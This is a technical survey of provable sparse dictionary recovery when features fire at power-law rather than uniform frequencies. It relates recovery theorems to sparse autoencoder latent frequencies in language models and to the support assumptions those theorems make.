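# Rare features and unequal feature frequencies in provable dictionary recovery

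## Background: sparse dictionaries, firing frequency and recovery

Dictionary learning assumes that each vector in a large set is a weighted sum of a few directions from a shared stock. The task is to find the directions, and which of them went into each vector, from the vectors alone. The problem grew out of research on images and the visual cortex, and engineers use its solutions to remove noise from pictures and detect edges. Since about 2023, dictionary learning has also been a standard tool of interpretability research, which studies what happens inside neural networks. There the vectors are internal states of a language model, and researchers hope that each direction stands for one thing the model represents, such as Arabic script or a legal citation.

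Several theorems give conditions under which a method can find the hidden directions. Most assume that every direction appears about equally often, which looks doubtful for language models.

### The model y = Ax

The usual model writes each sample as y = Ax, where y is a vector of d numbers and the dictionary A is a matrix with d rows and M columns. Each column is a unit vector called an *atom*. The vector x holds M coefficients, nearly all of them zero. The atoms with nonzero coefficients form the sample's *support*, and S is the number of atoms in it. In *Towards Learning Sparsely Used Dictionaries with Arbitrary Supports*, Awasthi and Vijayaraghavan (2018) generate x in two stages. They first draw the support, then independently draw a value for each atom in it. How often each atom appears depends only on the first stage.

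The interesting case has more atoms than dimensions (M > d). Infinitely many coefficient vectors x then produce the same y, so even if A is known, only a sparsity requirement can identify the right one.

An example with d = 2 shows how a rare atom can be missed. The dictionary has three atoms, a₁ = (1, 0), a₂ = (0, 1) and a₃ = (0.6, 0.8), and exactly one is active in each sample, with coefficient +1 or −1. Out of 1,000 samples, atom 1 is active in 600 on average, atom 2 in 399 and atom 3 in 1. There is a 37% chance (0.999 to the power 1,000) that atom 3 never appears in 1,000 samples, in which case a two-atom dictionary fits the data perfectly. If atom 3 appears once, as the point (0.6, 0.8), an analyst who does not know that only one atom is active at a time can explain the point as 0.6a₁ + 0.8a₂, without a third atom. With some measurement noise, the point could also pass for an outlier.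 The analyst needs several samples along the same line to make a case for a₃.

Fitting an atom also reduces the average error less when the atom is rare. A dictionary that contains only a₁ and a₂, and may use only one of them per sample, approximates (0.6, 0.8) by (0, 0.8). The squared error is 0.36, but it occurs in only one sample in 1,000, so the average squared error is 0.036% of the average squared length of the data. If the three atoms were equally common, the same omission would raise this to 12%.

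The example in the plane is atypical because its atoms are so close together. The inner product of a₂ and a₃ is 0.8, where 0 means a right angle and 1 means the same direction. Recovery theorems assume atoms that are much easier to tell apart. *New Algorithms for Learning Incoherent and Overcomplete Dictionaries* (Arora, Ge and Moitra, 2013) uses the standard condition, *incoherence*, which requires the inner product of any two different atoms to be at most μ/√d in absolute value, for some small μ. This is easy to satisfy in high dimensions, where random directions are incoherent with high probability even when M is a large power of d. The synthetic benchmark in *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) has 16,384 atoms in 768 dimensions, yet the cosine between an atom and its closest neighbour averages only about 0.15. If A is known and incoherent, and S is at most √d/(2μ), a linear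 program recovers x exactly. With d = 4,096 and μ = 1, that allows up to 32 active atoms. Dictionary learning is harder because A is also unknown.

### Sparse autoencoders and their samples

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it computes an *activation*, a vector of d numbers, for every token position. Superposition connects these activations to dictionaries. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a network representing more features than it has dimensions. The feature directions then have to overlap, so a readout along one picks up interference from others. This interference is rare when the features are sparse. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) turns superposition into a postulate with the same form as y = Ax, in which M greatly exceeds d. This postulate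 is still a hypothesis about language models, and the theorems below apply to them only to the extent that it holds.

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network with one hidden layer that researchers train to find such a dictionary. The version in Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, works as follows. The encoder turns an activation y into m numbers,

f = ReLU(W_e(y − b_d) + b_e),

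where ReLU replaces negative entries with zero. Each of the m units is a *latent*, and it fires on a token when its entry in f is positive. The decoder then rebuilds the activation as ŷ = W_d f + b_d. Training adjusts both matrices and both biases to reduce

‖y − ŷ‖² + λ‖f‖₁,

averaged over the data. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, the sum of the latents' values times a constant λ, pushes most latents to zero. The columns of W_d are the learned dictionary, one candidate atom per latent. Newer designs change the way latents switch on. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, for example, give each latent a learned threshold and penalise the number of active latents directly.

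The true atoms do not appear in that loss. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, aim for every unknown ground-truth vector to have a learned vector close to it. But as Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) stress in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, the objective rewards reconstruction and sparsity, and recovery of a specified structure is a separate endpoint. In the example in the plane, a dictionary without a₃ still reconstructs 99.96% of the data.

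In sparse autoencoder training, each sample is a model's activation vector at one token, so the sample count N in a theorem corresponds to a number of token positions, and an atom with frequency 1 in 1,000 is active on one token in 1,000. Bricken and colleagues ran a one-layer model on 40 million stretches of text from the Pile, a public text collection, took the activations at 250 tokens in each, and trained on just over 8 billion of the resulting vectors. The research group EleutherAI trained the sparse autoencoders it released for its small Pythia models on a similar number, 8.2 billion tokens, according to *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026).

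The correspondence is imperfect because theorems typically assume independent samples, and tokens from one document are not independent. Bricken and colleagues shuffled tokens from different texts together, which mixes the batches but does not add documents. An atom for an obscure subject may fire on hundreds of tokens in one article and then on none for a very long time. Those tokens probably carry less information than the same number of independent samples.

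### What counts as recovery

No method can recover the order or signs of A's atoms from the samples, because swapping two atoms along with their coefficients, or flipping the signs of an atom and its coefficients, leaves every sample unchanged. Arora and colleagues therefore call two dictionaries column-wise ε-close if, after some reordering and choice of signs, every matched pair of atoms is within distance ε. A learned dictionary that gets 999,999 atoms right and misses one does not meet this definition, however rarely the missing atom is active.

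Most sparse autoencoders allow only positive coefficients. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that a feature whose coefficient can take either sign therefore needs two latents that point in opposite directions. The coherence of such a pair is close to the maximum, so it is unclear whether the classical theory applies.

Peng and colleagues define two ways a learned dictionary can recover an individual atom. *Direction recovery* means that some latent's decoder vector has an inner product with the atom above a threshold η. *Activation recovery* means that some latent fires on nearly the same samples as the atom. They measure this match by the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the latent's firings on which the atom is present) and recall (the share of the atom's appearances on which the latent fires). Simple agreement would be a poor measure for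 rare atoms, because a latent that never fires has zero recall but still agrees with a 1-in-1,000 atom on 99.9% of samples.

The threshold for direction recovery can be much looser than the accuracy theorems guarantee. An inner product threshold of 0.9 allows an angle of 26 degrees, or a distance of about 0.45, whereas theorems usually allow the error ε to be arbitrarily small, given enough samples.

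A sparse autoencoder can learn accurate dictionary directions and still estimate the activations poorly. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) generated data from 3,072 equally common atoms in 768 dimensions, with an average of 60 active per sample. A standard sparse autoencoder matched the atoms with a mean cosine of 0.983, but its coefficients had a correlation of only 0.833 with the true ones. When they kept the decoder fixed and solved for each sample's coefficients separately, the correlation rose to 0.975. In this experiment, most of the error in the coefficients came from the encoder, which estimates them in a single pass.

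The true features of real models are unknown, so recovery cannot be checked as directly as in the toy example. The closest substitute is to study a feature that has an obvious outside test. Bricken and colleagues found a latent for Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens and is therefore about as rare as the 1-in-1,000 atom in the toy example. Of the tokens on which the latent fires, 81% are in Arabic script. It misses some Arabic tokens, including several instances of the prefix "al-", and a different Arabic latent fires on exactly those tokens. Its overall correlation with an automatic test for Arabic script is 0.74. It is hard to say whether this is a partial failure of activation recovery, because the model may well have several atoms for what a human reader sees as one concept.

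Some atoms cannot be recovered by any method. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) observes that reconstruction alone cannot separate two atoms that always occur together. A rare atom can end up in this position by chance. If it occurs in only two samples and a common atom is active in both, the data contain no sample that isolates the rare atom from the common one.

### What a guarantee contains

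A recovery guarantee has four parts: assumptions, an algorithm, a number of samples and an accuracy. *Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries* (2012) presented what its authors believed to be the first for dictionary learning with random coefficients, but it needed a square dictionary, M = d, and data without noise. Arora and colleagues then proved one for M > d. Their main theorem, in its simplest form and without noise, looks like this:

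| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Assumption on the atoms | incoherence, with parameter μ |
| Assumptions on the supports | each atom active with probability of order S/M; no three atoms active together more than a constant factor above chance; S no larger than a small constant times the smaller of M^(2/5) and √d/(μ log d) |
| Assumptions on the values | mean zero; size between 1 and a constant; independent of one another once the support is fixed |
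| Algorithm | clustering of the samples, then refinement, in polynomial time |
| Number of samples | of order (M²/S²) log M + M S² log M + M log M log(1/ε) |
| Accuracy | every atom within distance ε, up to order and sign, with high probability |

When two samples have no atom in common, incoherence keeps their inner product small, so a large inner product is evidence of a shared atom. The algorithm links pairs with large inner products and looks for clusters, one for each atom. Each sample belongs to one cluster for each of its active atoms, except that an atom occurring in only one sample has no cluster. Within the cluster of atom i, the samples vary most along the direction a_i, which gives a rough estimate of a_i that later rounds of averaging refine.

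### Firing frequency, uniform usage and power laws

The *firing frequency* p_i of atom i is the probability that it belongs to the support of a random sample. The frequencies of all M atoms add up to S, the average number of active atoms per sample. Bricken and colleagues measure a similar quantity for latents, the "feature density", which is the fraction of tokens on which a latent is nonzero. A latent's feature density matches an atom's frequency only when the latent has recovered that atom's activations.

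*Uniform usage* is the assumption that every p_i equals S/M, or lies within a constant factor of it. The support condition in the table above is an example. Awasthi and Vijayaraghavan explain, when they set up their random model, that no algorithm can recover the dictionary unless each atom appears reasonably often. The assumption therefore does more than simplify the proofs, but it is far stronger than requiring every atom to appear occasionally.

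The main alternative is a *power law*, in which the frequency p_i of the i-th most frequent atom is proportional to i^(−α), where α is the *tail exponent*. At α = 0 usage is uniform, and at α = 1 the tenth atom is a tenth as frequent as the first. The frequencies fall on a straight line with slope −α when plotted against rank on logarithmic axes. The most frequent of M atoms is M^α times as common as the least frequent, so with 10,000 atoms the ratio is 100 at α = 0.5 and 10,000 at α = 1. In synthetic tests of sparse autoencoders, Choi and colleagues vary α from 0 to 1, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use 0.5, with base frequencies from 0.4 down to 0.0005.

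A theorem that covers the whole dictionary needs enough samples for the rarest atom, because its conclusion is false if even one atom is missing. This requirement is easy to overlook under uniform usage, where all atoms are about equally rare and the ratio M/S in the sample count of Arora and colleagues is simply 1/p_i. Under a power law, 1/p_i for the rarest atom is larger than M/S. With a million atoms, ten of them active per token and α = 1, the rarest atom fires on about 7 tokens in 10 million, compared with 100 in 10 million under uniform usage. Putting M and S into the formula therefore gives the sample count for a dictionary whose rarest atom is about 14 times more common than the real one. Bricken and colleagues warned that many features are probably so rare that a sparse autoencoder might need a substantial fraction of the language model's own training text to find them.

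## Measuring how often language-model features fire

A language model's atoms are hidden, so researchers can't count their firings directly and instead count how often a sparse autoencoder's latents fire. Measuring the latents' frequencies well is routine. Most of the uncertainty about p_i comes from inferring the atoms' frequencies from those of the latents.

### Fitting the tail exponent

The analyst runs the model and the autoencoder over N tokens of text not used to train the autoencoder, and counts the number of tokens c_i on which each latent i is nonzero. The ratio c_i/N estimates the latent's firing frequency. The analyst then sorts the latents from most to least frequent and plots frequency against rank on logarithmic axes. If the points fall on a straight line, its slope is −α.

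A high R², the share of the variance that the line explains, does not show that the frequencies follow a power law when that line is fitted by least squares. Sorted data always fall from left to right, so many other distributions also give a high R². One is the lognormal, in which the logarithm of the frequency follows a bell curve. A straight line fitted to a large lognormal sample on these axes has an R² of about 0.82, however wide the bell curve is.

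Maximum likelihood is a better method. If p_i is proportional to i^(−α), the number of latents with a frequency above p is proportional to p^(−1/α). Papers on word counts often quote the exponent of the matching density, which is 1 + 1/α, as *Language-Statistical Analysis of Neural Audio Codec Tokens* (2026) explains, so a quoted exponent of 2 means α = 1. For the n latents above some cutoff p_min, the values ln(p_i/p_min) follow an exponential distribution with mean α. The maximum-likelihood estimate is therefore their average,

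α̂ = (1/n) Σ ln(p_i/p_min),

with a standard error of about α̂/√n. In the example with a million atoms, ten active per token and α = 1, a cutoff of 10^(−5) leaves 69,500 atoms and a standard error of 0.004. The choice of cutoff matters much more than this sampling error, so it makes sense to repeat the fit at several cutoffs. The estimate stays constant if the data follow a power law, and rises as the cutoff drops if they are lognormal. The cutoff should also be high enough that every latent above it has fired at least a few dozen times.

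The analyst can compare the two distributions by fitting both to the same latents above the same cutoff and computing the Akaike information criterion (AIC) for each. The AIC is twice the number of fitted parameters minus twice the log-likelihood, and lower is better. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) applies this test to word frequencies. The power-law exponent for human text is 1.08, and in text from successive generations of models, the power law's AIC is more than 4 points lower than the lognormal's in every generation. The published fits to latents described below use R² instead.

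The comparison matters for rare atoms because a lognormal curve gets steeper from common latents to rare ones. Compared with its slope at the top 2% of latents, it is about three times as steep at the median and about eight times as steep at the point where only 16% of latents are rarer. Measuring α on common latents and extending the line will therefore overestimate how often the rare ones fire.

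A frequency estimated from only a few firings needs a confidence interval. If a latent never fires in N tokens, solving (1 − p)^N = 0.05 gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/N on its firing frequency p. One firing gives a 95% interval from 0.025/N to 5.6/N, and ten firings give 4.8/N to 18.4/N. These calculations assume that tokens are independent, but tokens from the same article are not, so for latents with few firings it is safer to count the documents in which they fire.

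### Measured frequencies of latents

The early evidence consists of histograms of how often latents fire, plotted on a log scale. Bricken and colleagues found two humps, a main one and a smaller one made up of latents that almost never fire. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, found only one hump. They trained TopK autoencoders, which keep the k largest latents for each token and set the rest to zero, on GPT-2 small and on models from the GPT-4 series. Over 15 million tokens, the frequencies were roughly lognormal.

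Two properties of that histogram come from the method. The hump moves to lower frequencies as the number of latents m grows because a TopK autoencoder's firing frequencies add up to k, so their average is always k/m. The histogram also has a floor near 10^(−7) because, during training, Gao and colleagues treated a latent as dead if it had not fired for 10 million tokens, and gave dead latents an extra training signal. A latent that fires on average once in 10 million tokens has a 37% chance of not firing in any particular stretch of that length, so this rule often treats rare latents as dead.

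Ayonrinde (2024), in *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders*, fitted a power law to autoencoders that the same group had released with an earlier version of its paper. His formula has an offset β that flattens the top of the curve:

p_i ∝ 1/(i + β)^α.

For activations the size of GPT-2 small's, with counts over 100 million tokens, he obtained α ≈ 1.0 and β ≈ 6.8. With that offset, the most frequent latent is only 2.2 times as common as the tenth most frequent. The fit has an R² of 0.982 overall and 0.996 between ranks 100 and 20,000. Beyond rank 20,000, the latents fire less often than the curve predicts.

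Peter and Søgaard (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders*, found the same shape in a newer model. They trained TopK autoencoders with about 16,000, 32,000 and 65,000 latents on layer 2 of Gemma-2-2b. Least-squares fits gave exponents from 1.00 to 1.20, slightly lower for the larger dictionaries, and the rarest latents again fell well below the fitted line. The fits' R² values, 0.868 to 0.887, are not far above the 0.82 that a lognormal distribution would produce. They also counted firings over only 100,000 tokens. The average latent fired about 390 times in that sample, enough to estimate its frequency, but one a hundred times rarer fired only about four times.

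These results agree more than the labels "lognormal" and "power law" suggest. On a rank plot, a lognormal has a fairly straight stretch followed by a steep drop. Ayonrinde describes a curve of this shape, as do Peter and Søgaard. The cause of the drop is an open question. Ayonrinde attributes it to training, where a latent that seldom fires gets few gradient updates, becomes less useful, and fires even less. The drop could instead reflect how rare the rarest atoms really are.

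Ayonrinde has a second piece of evidence against uniform usage, which is useful because it does not depend on reading a slope off a plot. In one of his designs, each latent must fire on a fixed number of tokens per batch. Setting these numbers according to the fitted power law, rather than making them equal, improved "loss recovered" by more than 10%. Loss recovered measures how well the language model still predicts text when the reconstruction replaces the original activations.

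Similar curves appear in dense retrievers, the models that turn queries and documents into vectors for search. In *Latent Terms*, Clavié, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders with 32,768 latents, 16 of them active per token, on three retrievers. They used the latents as words in BM25, a classical search formula that gives rare terms more weight. For the retriever Nomic, they plotted how often each latent occurs in MS MARCO, a large search collection. The curve is roughly Zipfian (a power law with α near 1), but a group of latents at the top fire almost everywhere, and below them the curve falls more gently than it does for English words. The gentler slope could come from latents that each merge many finer atoms, since they classified most of the latents as broad topics, such as archaeology or software development.

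Image models have steeper curves. *Visual Words Meet BM25* (2026) reports exponents from 1.20 to 2.32 on seven image datasets. These exponents come from counting the images in which a latent fires, so they are not directly comparable with exponents from token counts.

Word counts are a helpful comparison because they extend much further into the tail. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) cites measurements from many languages, with the exponent changing at a frequency of about 10^(−4). The density exponent is about 2 for words above that frequency and 1.7 for rarer ones. The corresponding rank exponent α is 1.0 for common words and about 1.4 for rare ones.

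| Ranked items | Source | Counts taken over | α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latents, GPT-2 small | Ayonrinde | 100 million tokens | about 1.0, with offset 6.8 |
| Latents, Gemma-2-2b, layer 2 | Peter and Søgaard | 100,000 tokens | 1.00 to 1.20 |
| Latents, Nomic retriever, final layer | Clavié and colleagues | MS MARCO | no fit; gentler than words |
| Latents, image encoder, layer 26 | *Visual Words Meet BM25* | seven image datasets | 1.20 to 2.32 |
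| Words, human text | *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* | 31,204 distinct words | 1.08 |
| Words below a frequency of 10^(−4) | *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* | many languages | about 1.4 |

### Latents that fire on more than a tenth of tokens

The most frequent latents are hardly sparse. Gao and colleagues found that the two most frequent latents in layer 8 of GPT-2 small were the same in every autoencoder. One fires on about 40% of tokens, and more often later in the context. The other fires on about 35%, mostly early in the context.

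In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested whether training creates dense latents, which they define as latents that fire on more than 10% of tokens. At layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, they removed the subspace spanned by the dense latents from the activations and trained a new autoencoder on what was left. It learned almost no dense latents. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of ordinary latents, dense latents appeared as before. This is good evidence that dense latents reflect something in the activations. Some track the position within a sentence or paragraph, others track the uncertainty of the model's next prediction, and one that affects words starting with M fires on 15% of tokens.

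Dense latents often come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions, and most latents that fire on more than 30% of tokens have such a partner. These pairs probably arise when an atom's coefficient can take either sign. An atom active on 60% of tokens, for example, can show up as two latents that each fire on 30%. Other dense pairs may not correspond to a fixed concept. One pair in layer 12 seemed to separate casino facts from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from press conferences in another.

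The design of the autoencoder also affects the top of the ranking. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) compares many autoencoders and finds that typically only 0.02% to 0.04% of latents fire on more than 90% of tokens, though the share reaches 10.18% in one autoencoder for a Pythia model. In the median TopK autoencoder, the most frequent latent fires on 60% of tokens, while the median for each of four other designs is at least 99%. A fit for α should therefore leave out roughly the first hundred ranks or include an offset like Ayonrinde's.

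Dense signals fit poorly into recovery theorems. In the million-atom example, a signal present on 40% of tokens is 40,000 times as common as an atom would be under uniform usage. It may be better to treat such signals as a separate, low-dimensional part of the activations than as atoms.

### From latents back to atoms

Without activation recovery, a latent's firing frequency can be far from any atom's frequency, even if its firings are counted perfectly. For example, one latent in GPT-2 small detects the first token of a context. Gao and colleagues used contexts of 64 tokens, so only 1.6% of tokens come first, but the latent fires on about 30%. Its value is usually between 14.6 and 14.8 on first tokens and much smaller on the others where it fires. Gao and colleagues suspect that these smaller values are interference from other directions.

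Counting only values above, say, 10 would bring the estimate close to 1.6%. Peng and colleagues' definition of activation recovery allows this, since each latent can have its own threshold. For rare atoms, the choice of threshold can greatly change the estimate. If an atom is present on one token in a million and interference activates its latent on ten others in that million, the raw count is eleven times the true count.

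A latent can also cover only part of an atom, or several atoms. Suppose an autoencoder splits the most common atom of the million-atom example (frequency 0.695) into ten latents that fire on separate tokens. If each fires on about 7% of tokens, as often as the tenth atom, the top of the plot becomes flat. Ayonrinde's offset describes roughly this flattening, so it could come from splitting as well as from the atoms' own frequencies. By contrast, a latent that merges twenty rare atoms has about the sum of their frequencies, if they rarely occur together, and makes the tail look more populated than it is.

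The number of latents in a dictionary limits how far down the frequency ranking it can measure. At best, a dictionary of 32,768 latents covers the 32,768 most common atoms, and small dictionaries mostly learn the common ones. In the million-atom example, the last of these fires on 2 tokens in 100,000, which is 30 times as often as the rarest atom. What counts as rare also depends on the number of latents. To classify latents by frequency, *ContextBench* (2025) uses thresholds about eight times lower for an autoencoder with 131,000 latents than for a smaller one. It also excludes every latent that fires on fewer than 1 in 100,000 tokens, because latents that almost never fire are hard to interpret. This is sensible for a benchmark, but it removes the latents that matter most for studying the recovery of rare features.

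Some very rare latents probably do not stand for atoms. In a replication of Bricken and colleagues' experiment, about 60% of latents fired on fewer than 1 token in 10,000 and formed a clearly separate cluster. Their encoder vectors were almost identical (97.5% had a cosine above 0.95 with the cluster's average). If each latent had stood for a different atom, the encoders would have pointed in different directions. One input activated 95% of the cluster at once, and removing the cluster lowered the reconstruction score only from 92% to 91%.

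The cluster's origin is less clear. It could consist of useless latents that are dying because the sparsity penalty pushes them towards never firing. Their measured frequency would then depend mainly on when training stopped. But the latents fired more often late in training, which does not fit this explanation well. A second run with a different random seed also found nearly the same encoder direction (cosine 0.96), so the direction probably reflects something about the language model. When training forced the encoders away from that direction, a new cluster formed along another one. A later run on a two-layer model produced few such latents, and Gao and colleagues saw no second hump, so the cluster's size seems to depend heavily on the training setup. An analyst who finds such a cluster should check the cosines between encoders before including it in a fit.

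Training could be partly responsible for the power law. Ayonrinde speculates that latents that happen to fire often early in training receive more gradient updates, become more useful, and then fire even more. This feedback can produce a power law in latent frequencies even if the atoms' frequencies don't follow one. Counting latents more carefully would not rule this out, so evidence from outside autoencoders is valuable.

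### Concept frequencies in training data

Training data is one outside source of evidence on how often features fire. If atoms stand for concepts, concepts that are rare in the data should have rare atoms. In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) measured how often 4,029 concepts from 27 test sets appear in datasets of captioned images. They counted the image-caption pairs in which a concept appeared both in the caption and in the labels an image tagger gave the picture. More than two-thirds of the concepts were almost absent relative to the size of the datasets.

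The frequencies also correlated across four datasets of 3 million to 400 million pairs, with coefficients from 0.63 to 0.97. The correlations suggest that the long tail is a property of the web rather than of one particular crawl. This evidence for unequal usage does not rely on any autoencoder.

It is weak evidence about the value of α, though. Udandarao and colleagues did not fit an exponent, and their data are captions and images rather than the text of a language model, so a count of captions is not a count of tokens. Their concepts come from test sets, which include only concepts someone thought worth testing, so the full range of concepts probably has an even longer tail.

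A concept can also be so rare that the model never forms an atom for it. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) finds that language models learn rare tokens much later in training than common ones. Udandarao and colleagues found that image models' accuracy on a concept rises roughly in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency. On a test of 290 of the rarest concepts, such as the wormsnake, accuracy was up to 20 percentage points lower than on the standard ImageNet test. If models form no atoms for the rarest concepts, the rarest atom is more common than concept counts would suggest.

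### Plausible values for α and the rarest atoms

The atoms underlying a language model's activations are very unlikely to be equally common. On Ayonrinde's curve, the latent at rank 100 fires almost 190 times as often as the one at rank 20,000. If the atoms were equally common, the autoencoder would have to split and merge them on an enormous scale, and in just the right pattern, to produce such a smooth curve. The concept counts would also need a separate explanation.

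For the middle of the ranking, α ≈ 1 is the best current estimate, and 0.8 to 1.2 seems a reasonable range. The direct fits come from two small models, GPT-2 small and Gemma-2-2b, and agree with word counts. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also use a power law by default in their synthetic benchmark, but that choice follows from the same belief about concepts, so it adds no evidence. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) treats the distribution of true feature frequencies as unknown, although its predictions of how autoencoders scale depend on it.

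The tail is much less certain. Both fits to language-model latents drop below the line there, and rare words follow a steeper slope than common ones. If atoms behave like words, with α = 1 up to rank 10,000 and 1.4 after that, the rarest of a million atoms has a frequency of about 1.3 × 10^(−7). This is about five times lower than a single exponent of 1 predicts. The number of atoms M is also unknown, and it matters as much as α. The table below gives the frequency of the rarest atom when ten atoms are active per token on average and one exponent holds throughout. (At α = 1.2, the formula would put the most common atom above 1, so the calculation caps it at 1.)

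| α | M = 1 million | M = 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (uniform usage) | 1.0 × 10^(−5) | 1.0 × 10^(−6) |
| 0.8 | 2.1 × 10^(−6) | 2.1 × 10^(−7) |
| 1.0 | 7.0 × 10^(−7) | 6.0 × 10^(−8) |
| 1.2 | 1.3 × 10^(−7) | 8.2 × 10^(−9) |

Excluding uniform usage, the values span a factor of about 250, and current counts cannot narrow that range much. In the 15 million tokens behind Gao and colleagues' histogram, the rarest atom would appear about 30 times on average in the most favourable of these cases (α = 0.8 and a million atoms) and most likely not at all in the least favourable.

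## Finding the usage assumption in a recovery theorem

Language-model features probably differ in frequency by factors of thousands or more, so anyone applying a recovery theorem to them needs to know how much difference the theorem allows. That limit may not appear in the theorem's statement. In the 2013 paper by Arora and colleagues, the main theorem refers to a class of distributions, and the definition of that class covers only the coefficients' values. A sentence just before the definition contains the requirement that every atom be active with probability of order S/M.

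The usage assumption appears in the paragraph that describes how the support is generated. If the activation probability has no index i, as in θ or S/M, or if the support is "chosen uniformly at random", every atom is equally likely to be active. An activation probability of Θ(S/M) means that usage is uniform up to constant factors. Any single dictionary with positive frequencies satisfies this, because its frequencies all lie within some factor of S/M. But the constants in the theorem's sparsity limit and sample count depend on that factor, and papers usually do not work out how. In the million-atom example, the most common atom's frequency is 69,500 times S/M.

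### Support models in five recovery theorems

*Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries*, by Spielman, Wang and Wright, uses the simplest model, in which each atom enters the support independently with the same probability θ, so p_i = θ = S/M for every i. In *A Clustering Approach to Learn Sparsely-Used Overcomplete Dictionaries*, Agarwal, Anandkumar and Netrapalli (2013) instead draw exactly S atoms per sample, with every set of S atoms equally likely. Each atom again has frequency S/M, and any two atoms occur together with probability S(S − 1)/(M(M − 1)).

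Inequalities can replace these exact probabilities. Write p_ij for the probability that atoms i and j are both active, and p_ijk for three atoms. In symbols, the 2013 support conditions of Arora and colleagues are, for some constant c,

p_i = Θ(S/M) and p_ijk ≤ c³ p_i p_j p_k.

Two years later, Arora, Ge and colleagues (2015), in *Simple, Efficient, and Neural Algorithms for Sparse Coding*, required

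p_i = Θ(S/M) and p_ij = Θ(S²/M²).

The second half of each line limits how often atoms occur together, but only the 2015 version also restricts their individual frequencies. The 2013 version compares p_ijk with the atoms' own frequencies, so independent atoms satisfy it under any power law. The 2015 version compares p_ij with a fixed number, S²/M². In the million-atom example, atoms 1 and 2 would occur together in 24% of samples if they fired independently, but S²/M² is 10^(−10).

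Barak, Kelner and Steurer (2014), in *Dictionary Learning and Tensor Decomposition via the Sum-of-Squares Method*, have no condition on firing frequencies as such. They restrict the moments of the coefficients instead. For some even number t,

E[x_i^t] = 1 for every i, and E[x_i^(t/2) x_j^(t/2)] ≤ τ for every i ≠ j,

where τ roughly corresponds to the fraction of atoms that are active. Suppose atom i has coefficient +s_i or −s_i whenever it is active. The first condition then becomes p_i s_i^t = 1, so an atom can be rare if its coefficients are large. At t = 20, an atom a million times rarer than another needs coefficients only twice as large.

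A technical clause in the formal definition leaves little room for a power law. It requires the moments to be equal across atoms at every smaller even order too, after a common rescaling of all the coefficients. Equality at orders 2 and 4 means that p_i s_i² and p_i s_i⁴ are both the same for every atom, which is possible only if all the s_i are equal and all the p_i are equal. The theorem allows constant factors here, as well as differences in how often atoms take very small values, but it does not cover a range of a million to one.

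| Source | Condition on usage | Largest S, up to constants | Samples N, up to constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries* | independent, p_i = S/M; needs M = d | √M | M log M for uniqueness, M² log² M for the algorithm |
| Agarwal and colleagues | all sets of S atoms equally likely | smaller of d^(1/4) and M^(1/4) | M (log M + log d) |
| Arora and colleagues, 2013 | p_i = Θ(S/M), triples bounded relative to p_i p_j p_k | smaller of M^(2/5) and √d/(μ log d) | (M²/S²) log M + M S² log M + M log M log(1/ε) |
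| Arora and colleagues, 2015 | p_i = Θ(S/M), p_ij = Θ(S²/M²) | √d/(μ log d), with M at most a constant times d | M S, times logarithmic factors |
| Barak and colleagues | equal moments E[x_i^t] | τM, for a small constant τ | d^(O(t)), times a power of 1/τ |

The sample counts are not fully comparable, because the accuracies differ. Agarwal and colleagues guarantee only an approximate dictionary at the S in the table, and guarantee exact recovery when the coefficients are ±1 and S is at most of order both d^(1/5) and M^(1/6). The 2015 count applies to the starting dictionary and to each later round of improvement. Together, these steps bring every atom to within an error of order √(S/d).

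### How the 2015 algorithm isolates one atom

The 2015 algorithm alternates between estimating the coefficients and improving the dictionary. This works only from a starting dictionary that is already roughly right, with every column within about 1/log d of its atom. Arora and colleagues find one by a spectral method, which goes as follows:

1. Pick two samples u and v, with supports U and V.
2. Take N fresh samples y and compute the d × d matrix Q = (1/N) Σ ⟨y, u⟩⟨y, v⟩ y yᵀ. Samples that have an atom in common with both u and v tend to get large weights.
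3. Compute the two largest singular values of Q, σ₁ and σ₂, and the top singular vector z.
4. Keep z as an estimate of an atom if σ₁ is at least of order S/M, σ₂ is below a small constant times S/(M log M), and z is not within 1/log M of a vector already on the list.
5. Repeat with new pairs until the list has M vectors.

If u and v share exactly one atom, z should be close to it. To see why, let b_i = ⟨a_i, u⟩ and b′_i = ⟨a_i, v⟩. When atom i is in U, b_i is close to the atom's coefficient in u. When it is not, b_i is only interference from the atoms that are in U, and incoherence keeps it small. Taking the expectation of Q over y gives a signal

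Σ p_i c_i b_i b′_i a_i a_iᵀ, summed over the atoms i in both U and V,

plus three error terms:

E₁ = Σ p_i c_i b_i b′_i a_i a_iᵀ, summed over all other atoms i,

E₂ = Σ p_ij b_i b′_i a_j a_jᵀ, summed over all i ≠ j,

E₃ = Σ p_ij (b_i b′_j + b′_i b_j) a_i a_jᵀ, summed over all i ≠ j.

Here c_i is the average fourth power of atom i's coefficient when the atom is active. There are no other terms because the coefficients have mean zero and are independent given the support.

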